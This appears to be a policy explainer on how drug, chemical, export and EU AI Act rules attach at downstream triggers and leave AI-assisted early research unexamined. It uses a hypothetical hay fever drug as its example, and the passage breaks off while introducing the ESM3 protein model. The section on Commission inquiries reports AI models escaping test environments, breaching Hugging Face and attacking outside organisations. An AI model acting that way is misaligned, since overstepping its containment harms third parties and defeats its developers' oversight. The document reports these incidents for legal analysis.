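# AI in early-stage research and the limits of product regulation

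## How rules attach to products and leave research out

Product regulation sets legal conditions on goods before and while people use them. In many countries it covers medicines, industrial chemicals and, more recently, AI systems. A regulator's powers usually begin at a particular event, such as an application to sell a medicine or the manufacture of a chemical in bulk, and don't cover most of the research that comes before it.

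Upstream research is the work done before a product exists or anyone submits one for review. Approval testing, manufacture, sale and use are downstream. AI has moved quickly into upstream research. Chemists use it to choose which molecules to make, biologists use it to design proteins and DNA, and some laboratories let software run the experiments. Where no authority reviews upstream research, none reviews the AI used in it. This is relevant to two concerns: that someone might design a harmful biological agent long before any regulator starts reviewing it, and that an AI model might acquire a dangerous capability, one that would materially help a person cause severe harm, before anyone outside the developer knows.

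### Regulatory triggers

A regulatory trigger is the event that makes a rule apply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used nearly the same words in a rule on new chemicals in the Federal Register (1986), where it called a substance's first manufacture "the event that triggers an obligation" to notify the agency. The common triggers are these:

- An application. Anyone who wants to try a new drug on people in the United States must first file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987).
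- A sale. Section 505(a) of the US drug law, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), keeps a new drug out of interstate commerce until an approved application for it is in effect. That permission is a product approval.
- Public funding. A White House policy of November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.
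- A physical order. Certified suppliers under that policy verify the customer and the sequence before they supply anything, a practice called synthesis screening.
- A quantity made. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the chemicals law known as REACH, obliges a manufacturer or importer to register a substance at one tonne or more a year.
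- An export. US export rules cover technology and software as well as goods. They leave out what arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it, as the Commerce Department's export bureau sets out in BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

Laws on AI also base rules on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets the threshold for its most closely regulated models at 10^25 operations, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the US think tank Third Way.

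None of these events is harmful in itself. Lawmakers choose them because officials can observe them and because they tend to accompany the risk. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept such proxies as a routine part of law. Problems arise when a proxy no longer tracks the risk. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the largest ones in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold.

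The first human dose has lasted much better as a trigger for drug law, because a drug can hardly hurt a patient before someone takes it. But a dangerous design, or a model that can produce one, can fully exist before anyone applies for any kind of approval.

### The tools, and two kinds of research

Four kinds of AI tool matter in early-stage research. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, read papers, write code and suggest experiments. Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and are used for prediction or design. Many authors call them biological design tools; *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the examples of AlphaFold2, which predicts how a protein folds, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Models for molecules and materials estimate properties such as solubility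 or crystal stability, and propose structures that should have the desired properties. Automated laboratories, sometimes called self-driving labs, run experiments with little or no human involvement.

These tools speed up the design-build-test-learn cycle, the subject of *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a paper from EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium. A researcher designs something on a computer, builds it, tests it and uses the result in the next design. Work that never leaves the computer is called in silico research. The Congressional Research Service stresses that somebody still has to synthesize and test a design before anyone knows whether it is useful. Several of the triggers, most importantly the DNA order, occur during that physical step.

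Researchers have already used an AI model to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, and have made them in the laboratory. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that their precautions were largely voluntary. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told the magazine that rules on laboratories and pathogens already exist and that the difficulty is connecting them "to the new upstream capability to design biology digitally."

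Which regulatory trigger could cover a tool also depends on who makes it. A handful of companies produce the leading language models, while many research groups in many jurisdictions produce biological tools. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that this makes self-regulation less likely to succeed for biological tools. Compute thresholds may not identify the risky ones either.

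Research that uses AI and research on AI are different activities, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A chemist who asks a model to rank candidate molecules is doing chemistry, so the laws that might apply are those on drugs, chemicals and laboratories, whereas AI laws might apply to a computer scientist who trains a new model and measures what it can do. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act makes this distinction. It excludes research on AI systems before they reach the market, but an ordinary AI system remains subject to the Act when a scientist uses it for research.

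Training a biological AI model is research on AI, and designing a protein with it is research that uses AI. A rule aimed at the developer can therefore miss the laboratory that later uses the model. Regulating the laboratory instead comes too late to affect what the developer trained.

### One candidate, from computer to pharmacy

A hypothetical case shows when rules start to apply. A small American company wants to make a hay fever tablet that does not cause drowsiness. Its chemists use a language model to summarize the literature, then a molecular model to score a hundred thousand structures, and they pick twenty. One of these, H-7, will eventually reach pharmacies, but at this point no medicines authority knows it exists. *Regulating AI in drug discovery* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance on AI excludes drug discovery.

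The chemists make a few grams of each compound. The usual laboratory rules on workplace safety and waste apply. Had the company been in Europe, REACH would not have required registration, since a few grams is far below the one-tonne threshold. To test the compounds, the company also needs the human protein they are meant to block, so it orders the gene for that protein from a DNA supplier. The supplier, a private firm, may check the sequence and the customer. It may therefore be the first outsider to examine any part of the project, but it sees only a harmless human gene, not H-7.

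The company then tests the compound in cells and animals. US regulations exempt a drug intended solely for such tests if the company ships it under set conditions. An animal care committee usually reviews how the company treats the animals, but this review has little to do with the compound.

The FDA first learns of H-7 when the company wants to give it to a person and files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The Code of Federal Regulations lists what goes into an IND: the structure of the drug if known, how the company makes it and keeps it pure, the results of the toxicity studies, and a plan for the trial. For animal studies covered by the good laboratory practice rules, the company must also state whether it followed those rules, so the FDA does learn a little about how the company did the earlier work. The list does not include how the company found the molecule, though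 the FDA may request any other relevant information. A local ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, asks whether the volunteers understand the risks and have consented.

From here on, officials see a great deal. Phase 1 trials look for side effects in 20 to 80 people, usually healthy ones. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works in up to about 300 patients, and phase 3 trials do so in up to 3,000. The company then submits a new drug application with all its animal and human data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the file is complete enough to review, and aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months. Once H-7 is on sale, the agency continues to monitor its safety, which is the last stage described in the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*.

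Most compounds never reach the stage where these rules apply. An archived article in FDA Consumer, the agency's magazine, called the FDA's role in early drug research "small" and cited an industry estimate that of 5,000 compounds entering preclinical testing, five reach human trials and one may reach the pharmacy. The estimate is old, and AI may have changed the odds since, but the FDA's public guide still says that most drugs tested in animals never reach human testing or FDA review. In the invented case, the nineteen other compounds, the hundred thousand structures the model scored, and the model itself stay in the company's files.

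### Three things called a blind spot

Critics who call this a blind spot may mean that no rule applies, that a rule applies but nobody checks compliance, or that an authority checks for a different harm. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

While H-7 is only a structure on a screen, no drug regulation applies to it. US biosafety policy has a similar limit. The Congressional Research Service reports that the White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even on models that could be used to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern, such as a listed country, takes part. More inspectors would not affect such work, because they would have no rule to enforce.

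US chemicals law sets conditions on some research without requiring a check before the work begins. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a firm may make small quantities of a new substance for research without the notice that the EPA otherwise requires 90 days before manufacture. Among other conditions, the firm may not distribute the substance to consumers, and it must warn anyone it passes the substance to of health risks. The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* states that the firm need not apply for the exemption. The firm decides for itself whether it qualifies, though the EPA can ask it to justify that decision and advises it to be ready to do so. A short notification or an occasional audit would close much of this kind of gap without adding to the rules on how researchers handle the substance.

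The FDA reviews the IND thoroughly, but its primary objectives, set by regulation, are the safety and rights of the trial's subjects and, in phases 2 and 3, the quality of the evidence. Neither objective covers whether the software that proposed H-7 could also help design something harmful. An official could review the whole file perfectly and learn nothing about the potential for misuse. This situation is the easiest to overlook because outsiders can mistake the review for a check on misuse. Fixing it would require a wider mandate and probably staff with different training.

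### Why lawmakers spare research

Some of these gaps are deliberate. A research exemption is a clause that excludes research from a rule that would otherwise cover it, and legislators have given several reasons for writing such clauses.

One reason for leaving research out of these rules is the freedom of science, which the EU AI Act names in recital 25 together with support for innovation. American export rules protect openness by exempting fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If the researchers decide to keep their results restricted or proprietary, the export rules can apply.

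Another reason is volume, because the harm from most chemicals depends on how much reaches people or the environment. Legal requirements therefore increase with production, and REACH requires more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Substances used in scientific research in amounts below one tonne a year can also be exempt from separate rules on authorisation and restriction. According to the EU chemicals agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (ECHA, 2017), the purpose is to encourage innovation.

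It is also hard to regulate something whose nature nobody yet knows. The EPA declined to set a numerical limit for "small quantities" in its 1986 rule because no single limit would suit the variety of research in the chemical industry, and everyone who commented on the proposal agreed. It also accepted that a firm looking for a pesticide will probably not know the pesticidal properties of a substance when it first makes the substance. A form that asks about a product's uses and hazards is hard to fill in at that stage. If only a few compounds in thousands ever reach a patient, an authority that reviewed them all would spend nearly all its effort on compounds that no one will ever take.

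Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, told Scientific American that policymakers worry about overregulation halting useful research.

These reasons are strong where harm grows with exposure. A gram of an untested solvent in a fume hood endangers a few people at most. The reasons are weaker where a small quantity can multiply, as the EPA recognized four decades ago. According to the Federal Register notice, it was still considering a different definition of "small quantities" for microorganisms because field tests release them into the environment. A design file or a trained model has no weight, and anyone who holds it can copy it, so a threshold in tonnes doesn't measure what it could do.

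The American exemptions for laboratory drugs and research chemicals date from the 1980s, and REACH from 2006. In those years, FDA Consumer could still describe computer design as a source of clues about which compounds to make. Lawmakers who exempted research then were not considering AI that designs proteins or runs a laboratory. The EU AI Act was written specifically to regulate AI, and it also exempts research.

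## Medicines: why regulators do not examine AI in drug discovery

Medicines regulators have also started to write guidance on AI, but they ask almost nothing of companies at the stage when chemists choose a molecule. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how a company can show that an AI model is reliable enough to support a decision about a drug. The draft excludes drug discovery. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had adopted a paper on the same subject four months earlier. The paper discusses discovery, but the EMA expects little of a company at that stage until the company uses the results as evidence. Both approaches make sense if later tests will catch a bad drug candidate before it can hurt a patient.

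### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its recommendations bind neither companies nor the agency. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, also from the FDA, the agency drew on more than 500 submissions with AI components that it received between 2016 and 2023 for these recommendations.

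The central notion is the context of use, which the FDA defines as the specific role and scope of a model in answering a particular question. The agency does not propose to certify models in general. It wants evidence that a model is credible, meaning that people have grounds to trust its performance, in one context of use at a time. The company works through seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
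2. Define the context of use: what the company will model, how it will use the output, and whether other evidence will also count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Two invented cases illustrate the first three steps. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. Model risk depends on how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong answer would be. Here the model's prediction alone determines who goes home, and a mistake could leave someone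 without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the risk is high.

An AI system inspects images of Drug B's vials to check that each holds the right volume. A wrong volume could also do harm, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample from every batch, which reduces the model's influence, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

In step 4, the agency may want more information about higher-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may request the model's architecture, the origin of the training data, how the company trained the model, and its performance on test data kept separate from the development data. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little. If the model falls short at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change its modelling approach, or give up that use of the model.

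All seven steps are about whether an output is right. The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that an output leads to an incorrect decision with a bad outcome, not as "risk intrinsic to the model."

### How the draft excludes discovery

The FDA's scope clause unconditionally excludes the use of AI in drug discovery. It also excludes the use of AI for operational efficiency, such as allocating resources or drafting a submission, but only if this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

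Footnote 10 extends the exclusion to the rest of the document. The FDA acknowledges there that the "drug product life cycle" generally includes discovery, but defines the term for its own purposes as the nonclinical (laboratory and animal studies), clinical, postmarketing and manufacturing phases. Every later recommendation about the life cycle therefore applies only after someone has found the molecule.

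Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the draft names as a contact, said at a conference in December 2025 that using AI to predict how a protein folds, for example, is out of scope (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). By then the FDA's drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, most of them for cancer drugs. Fakhouri saw "significant gray areas" in manufacturing and in the running of clinical trials, where a company might not mention its AI in a submission but an FDA inspector can still examine it. She wanted more guidance on those areas, which did not include discovery.

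The exclusion limits the scope of the guidance but does not change the FDA's legal powers, including its power to request more information when it reviews an IND. But the draft does not tell companies what the FDA expects of a model used to propose a molecule.

In July 2026, a timeline in Drug Discovery News listed the draft document as "still pending finalization." That month the drug centre updated its list of planned guidance, which then ran to 85 documents. The addition on AI concerns software assurance in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*), both of which come after drug discovery.

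Turnover at the top of the agency makes the timetable hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the commissioner, Marty Makary, had left, along with the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, called AI a top priority, but by December he was leaving too, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The agency's official position has not changed. On a web page dated November, the FDA (2026) calls a regulatory framework for AI "a key priority."

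### When discovery results become evidence

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) treats drug discovery as the first stage of that lifecycle. It grades uses of AI by patient risk, which is high if the use affects patient safety, and by regulatory impact, which is high if the use substantially affects a regulator's decision. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the EMA dropped the phrase "high risk," which it had used in its 2023 draft, because the EU AI Act gives that phrase its own meaning.

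The EMA devotes one paragraph to AI in drug discovery. It writes that such use can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance affects only the developer. The EMA is describing a common situation, not exempting the whole stage. If the results contribute to the evidence submitted for review, the developer should follow the principles for nonclinical development. It should also check its models and datasets for bias, including bias against people whose genetic makeup differs from the majority's.

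In the hay fever tablet example, the company's model picks out H-7, and tests in cells and animals then suggest the compound is safe. The company can base its application on those tests, without using the model's output as evidence.

Suppose instead that the company justifies leaving out an animal study by citing the same model's prediction that H-7 will not harm the heart. The prediction is now part of the case for the drug. In Europe, the company's standard operating procedures for nonclinical studies should then extend to the model, and good laboratory practice rules on computer systems and data may apply. If the model also helps to design the first human trial, the EMA may expect the company to test it prospectively. The FDA's draft would probably cover the prediction too, since the agency gives reducing animal studies as an example of a use within its scope.

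The two agencies therefore differ less than their scope clauses suggest. In both systems, regulation applies when a result is used as evidence, whatever the software's original purpose. The European paper goes further by listing ethical principles for every phase, including "societal and environmental well-being," and referring developers to a self-assessment checklist. A company could interpret that phrase to include misuse, but that would be the company's own interpretation.

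In January 2026 the two agencies jointly issued ten principles. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) recommends, among other things, a clear context of use, documented data sources, and validation in proportion to risk. It does not mention discovery. The agencies define their subject as AI that generates or analyses evidence across the life cycle, "including nonclinical, clinical, post-marketing, and manufacturing phases." The word "including" leaves some room for other phases, but the principles still cover only AI used to generate or analyse evidence, and they are narrower than the EMA's own 2024 paper.

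The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* sets out voluntary principles that companies "can consider". The law firm McGuireWoods notes that they are not formal guidance but indicate what future guidance may contain.

### The argument from later testing

The FDA's scope clause gives no reason for excluding discovery, and the EMA offers only its remark about the developer. The trade publication Pink Sheet came closer to the reasoning in its account of the EMA's 2023 draft: the risk depends largely on what happens if the AI reaches a wrong conclusion, and early discovery is a case in point. Spelled out, the argument would run like this:

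1. A discovery model proposes candidates, and nobody takes a candidate at that stage.
2. Before patients can buy the drug, the company must test it in the laboratory, in animals and in people, and a regulator must review the results.
3. Those tests measure what the compound does, so they work equally well whether a chemist or an algorithm proposed it.
4. They stop most candidates that are unsafe or ineffective.
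5. A mistake by a discovery model therefore costs the developer time and money but seldom harms a patient.
6. An agency that exists to protect patients gains little by examining the model.

The first two premises are hardly in dispute. The third is the most important, and it is sound, because if H-7 damages the liver, it does so regardless of how the company found it. The fourth is a matter of degree. Companies and regulators reject most compounds, but that does not mean they catch every harmful one. Trial volunteers bear some of the remaining risk, and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because some harms appear only then.

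AI could weaken the third premise by changing the tests. The two agencies expect it to reduce reliance on animal testing by predicting toxicity better. If a company used one model both to choose a compound and to assess its safety, the safety assessment could repeat the errors made in choosing the compound. The agencies partly address this risk. The FDA recommends test data independent of the data used to develop the model, and the EMA recommends newly acquired data when the stakes are high. The argument still holds as long as reviewers examine the model that replaces the animal study.

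Later tests also don't cover the compounds that a model wrongly rejects. If a model consistently rejects drugs that would help people with an uncommon genotype, those patients lose a treatment and nobody finds out. The EMA's advice on bias addresses this problem, but only once the results become part of the evidence. But chemists missed good compounds long before they had AI, and no approval system reviews drugs that companies never develop. The argument is still strong when applied to the safety of people who take medicines.

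### Why it does not cover misuse

The argument that later testing will catch a model's mistakes does not cover misuse, where the danger comes from a model that works. In 2022 researchers reported that a model built for drug discovery could also propose highly toxic molecules. A company looking for a medicine would eliminate such a molecule in testing, but someone who wants to poison people would choose it for its toxicity.

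The second premise fails in this case. A person who wants a poison has no reason to ask permission to sell it, so the animal studies, the trials and the review never take place. Product approval therefore gives a regulator no power over that person.

A similar risk exists inside an honest company. If one of the nineteen other compounds in the hay fever project proves dangerously toxic, the company abandons it and patients are safe. But the structure and the model that proposed it still exist, and a thief or a disloyal employee could copy them. We can't judge from this how great the danger is, because turning a structure in a file into a weapon would take much more work, but clinical testing is not what keeps the danger low.

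Removing footnote 10 would not solve the problem either. If the FDA applied its seven steps to discovery, a reviewer would ask what question the model answers and what would happen if the answer were wrong. A model that predicted toxicity very accurately would do well, as it should for patients' sake, but the same accuracy would make it more useful to a poisoner. The draft does mention security in a footnote, where the FDA puts cybersecurity risk out of scope but advises companies to consider it. The framework has no question about misuse, so the agency would have to add one.

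Medicines regulators can reasonably argue that preventing misuse is not their task. In their joint principles, the EMA and the FDA state that authorities approve drugs when quality, efficacy and safety have been demonstrated and the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgment does not cover what a third party might do with the company's software. Drug reviewers would also see only the companies that intend to file an application. Both agencies encourage companies to consult them early, and a company might delay doing so if it expected a security investigation to follow.

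This reply explains convincingly what a medicines agency is for, but it assumes that examining the model is somebody else's job. If the authorities responsible for AI, biosecurity and chemical weapons have equally good reasons to leave research alone, nobody will examine the model, even though each authority may be right about its own mandate. The early meetings that medicines agencies offer don't solve this problem, because the company decides whether to request one and what to ask.

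### What the industry wants

The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) represents research-based drug companies. In a position paper published a month after the EMA's, EFPIA (2024) supports the agency's risk-based approach but goes further on drug discovery. The EMA wrote that AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact. EFPIA quotes that sentence and gives AI in discovery as an example of an area outside the remit of the EMA and the national authorities, because it affects neither a drug's balance of benefits and risks nor a regulatory decision. An agency may still examine low-impact uses of AI, but not those outside its remit.

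EFPIA also wants the EMA to be the authority that oversees AI in medicines development. It considers AI systems used solely for medicines research and development exempt from the EU AI Act, and says most would not count as high-risk even without the exemption. It believes existing law and future EMA guidance would be enough to deal with any gaps.

EFPIA has a commercial interest in light regulation, but its objection to duplicate rules is reasonable where the EMA already reviews the evidence. In discovery there is no such review to duplicate. If EFPIA is right on both counts, neither the EMA nor the authorities that enforce the AI Act would examine a model that companies use only to find new molecules. EFPIA says companies will follow the industry's strict rules in any case, "especially" in clinical development and the monitoring of side effects, which both come after discovery.

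The EMA and EFPIA disagree more openly about disclosure. The EMA may request the full model architecture, development logs and training data for AI that has a high impact or poses a high risk to patients in a clinical trial. EFPIA calls a requirement to submit all this disproportionate. It accepts that companies may have to give a scientific rationale and enough technical detail for an assessment, but it is concerned about trade secrets and patients' privacy.

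It also points out that drug companies often work with outside AI developers, who treat their code and training data as secret and may own the rights to them. The makers of H-7 might therefore be unable to tell a regulator how their model was trained. An authority that wanted to know what such a model can do would have to ask its developer, who has no drug to submit and may never deal with a medicines regulator.

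## Research exemptions in AI law

A company that builds a drug-discovery model may never file anything with a medicines agency, but in Europe it has to consider the EU AI Act. The Act sets duties for those who supply or use AI systems, and separate duties for those who supply general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act is taking effect in stages, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

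A research model can fall outside the Act in two ways. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt certain research. The duties concerning the most serious risks also apply only to general-purpose models, and a model trained on proteins may not count as one.

### What Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose ..." along with their output.

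Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model, commercial or not, "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service." A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or for its own use.

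The word "sole" makes the exemption in Article 2(6) narrow. A model that serves researchers and also answers customers' questions does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that a general chatbot used by a scientist does not qualify either.

If the makers of H-7, the hay fever tablet, had worked in Europe, the Act would have covered the language model that summarized papers for them, because its developer built it for all kinds of customers. The molecular model that scored a hundred thousand structures would have had a stronger claim to the exemption if its developer built it only to find molecules. But the company wants to sell a tablet, and the Act doesn't define "scientific research and development," so it's unclear whether commercial work like this qualifies.

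Other EU laws differ in what they count as scientific research, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. EU data protection law interprets the term broadly, to include applied and privately funded work. REACH, the chemicals law, distinguishes small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing a product or process. Pistillo suggests that scale and purpose could also help to interpret the AI Act, but concedes that scale is an awkward test because some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a very large scale.

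Recital 25 of the EU AI Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the latter term refers to research on AI products. The recital therefore does not settle whether the research exemption covers a drug company whose product is a tablet. If EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical trade association, is right that most AI systems used in drug research are not high-risk, the exemption would make little difference to them, because the Act imposes few requirements on systems that are not high-risk.

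### When the exemptions end

The research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act ends when a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 25, a system that results from exempt research must comply with the Act from then on. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A model loses the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act if its developer begins to use it for something other than science, and publishing the model may have the same effect. Computer scientists routinely post code and trained models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face when they publish a paper. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that those who do so may be liable under the Act, because its drafters did not take this practice into account. A university group that shares its model for others to check could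 therefore acquire duties, while a company that keeps a similar model private might not. That result is odd if the aim is to find dangerous models early, since outsiders can at least examine the university's model.

The boundaries are unclear to researchers and companies. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission statement, stakeholders have asked for better guidance on how both articles work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development.

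### Models that stay inside the company

AI developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and a company could keep a model in-house permanently. Its staff might use such a model to write code, review security or help train the next model. The Act does not expressly address whether this internal use counts.

Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act covers most internal use of AI by companies. For AI systems, the argument starts from the Act's definition of putting into service, which includes supply "for own use in the Union." A company that gives its European staff an internal coding agent has arguably put that agent into service. The staff's employer may also qualify as a "deployer", which the Act defines as an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. If the company runs the system abroad and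 its European staff use the results, the Act may still apply because it has a clause covering output used in the Union.

General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, which applies to them only once they are on the market. Before then, the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities". Pistillo relies here on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model does little useful work in a company until someone connects it to tools and data, and at that point it is part of a system. On this reading, the duties begin when staff start using the model for their work, rather than when customers do. Pistillo adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones, as the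 opposite reading implies.

Articles 2(6) and 2(8) would then protect much less than a developer might hope. Article 2(6) would cover models that a company builds and uses only for science. Pistillo's examples include models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, and small models built to understand how neural networks compute. A model that improves the company's next product would not qualify. Article 2(8) would cover only the period before any deployment, even to the company's own staff. It is unclear which steps in that period, from the first experiments to the final rounds of training, are exempt.

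Weil, a law firm that advises companies on the Act, starts from the opposite presumption. On whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally, Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says "Generally, no." It also relies on recital 97, but on a different sentence, which lifts the duties from a provider's own model if the internal process is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's Guidelines on general-purpose models list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

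The sentence that Weil relies on is the Act's most direct statement about internal use, yet Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. The sentence weakens the claim that nearly all internal use is covered. But it may not help a company that uses one model to build the next one it will sell, because the company may struggle to show that this use is not essential to its product. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes with suitable modesty that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

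Both sides also rely heavily on recitals, which help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo raises this objection to a generous reading of a recital on scientific use, and a developer could raise it against using recital 97 to extend Article 3(63). The geographical scope is also uncertain, because no court has said what "own use in the Union" means for a company that does most of its research in California.

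### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the Commission a reason to test these readings. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributed "the broadest confirmed role in the incident" to an internal-only research model. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

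The two companies gave the Commission's AI Office some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests under the new powers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One point was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

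In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to a press report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or possibly January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

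It is disputed whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers say the research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority, and both incidents happened during tests.

This argument has a firm basis in the text because Article 2(8) names testing. Even Pistillo's broad reading leaves tests before deployment outside the Act, so it would not defeat the argument if OpenAI's staff were only evaluating the research model. But Article 2(8) exempts only tests done before the model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption would be much harder to claim if Anthropic was testing a version of Claude already on sale, or if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model in their work.

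An unplanned escape does not fit well within the exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Commission could argue that the exception applies because the agents acted on real organisations' systems, but that would not show that the escape was a trial of the system for its intended purpose.

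The duty to assess risk may be a better route. Article 55 obliges providers of the most closely regulated models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice for these providers applies this duty to a model's whole life, including development before release. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a company had poorly assessed the risks of a model it had already placed on the market, or later placed there, without having to treat the test itself as a regulated activity. The argument is weaker for models that a company never releases, which may include the internal-only model in the OpenAI incident.

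The companies themselves disclosed both incidents. Whatever the Commission decides about its powers, it was not supervising the tests when the models got out.

### Why a specialised model may have no duties on systemic risk

The provider of a biological AI model that neither exemption covers may still have no duty to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because Article 55 applies only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The Act links systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and to foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Recital 110 gives biological and chemical risks as examples, including lower barriers to weapons development.

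Article 55 therefore applies only to models that are general-purpose and have capabilities that create systemic risk. It does not cover a specialised model that is not general-purpose, however dangerous that model is.

Under the Commission's Guidelines, a model meets the indicator for the first test if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models that fall outside include those for playing chess and for modelling weather or physical systems.

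For the second test, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that level.

The Guidelines are not binding, but a developer deciding whether it has duties under the Act will probably read them first. They call for case-by-case assessment and acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

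### The protein model ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies some information about a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and the model predicts the rest, so researchers can use it to design new proteins.

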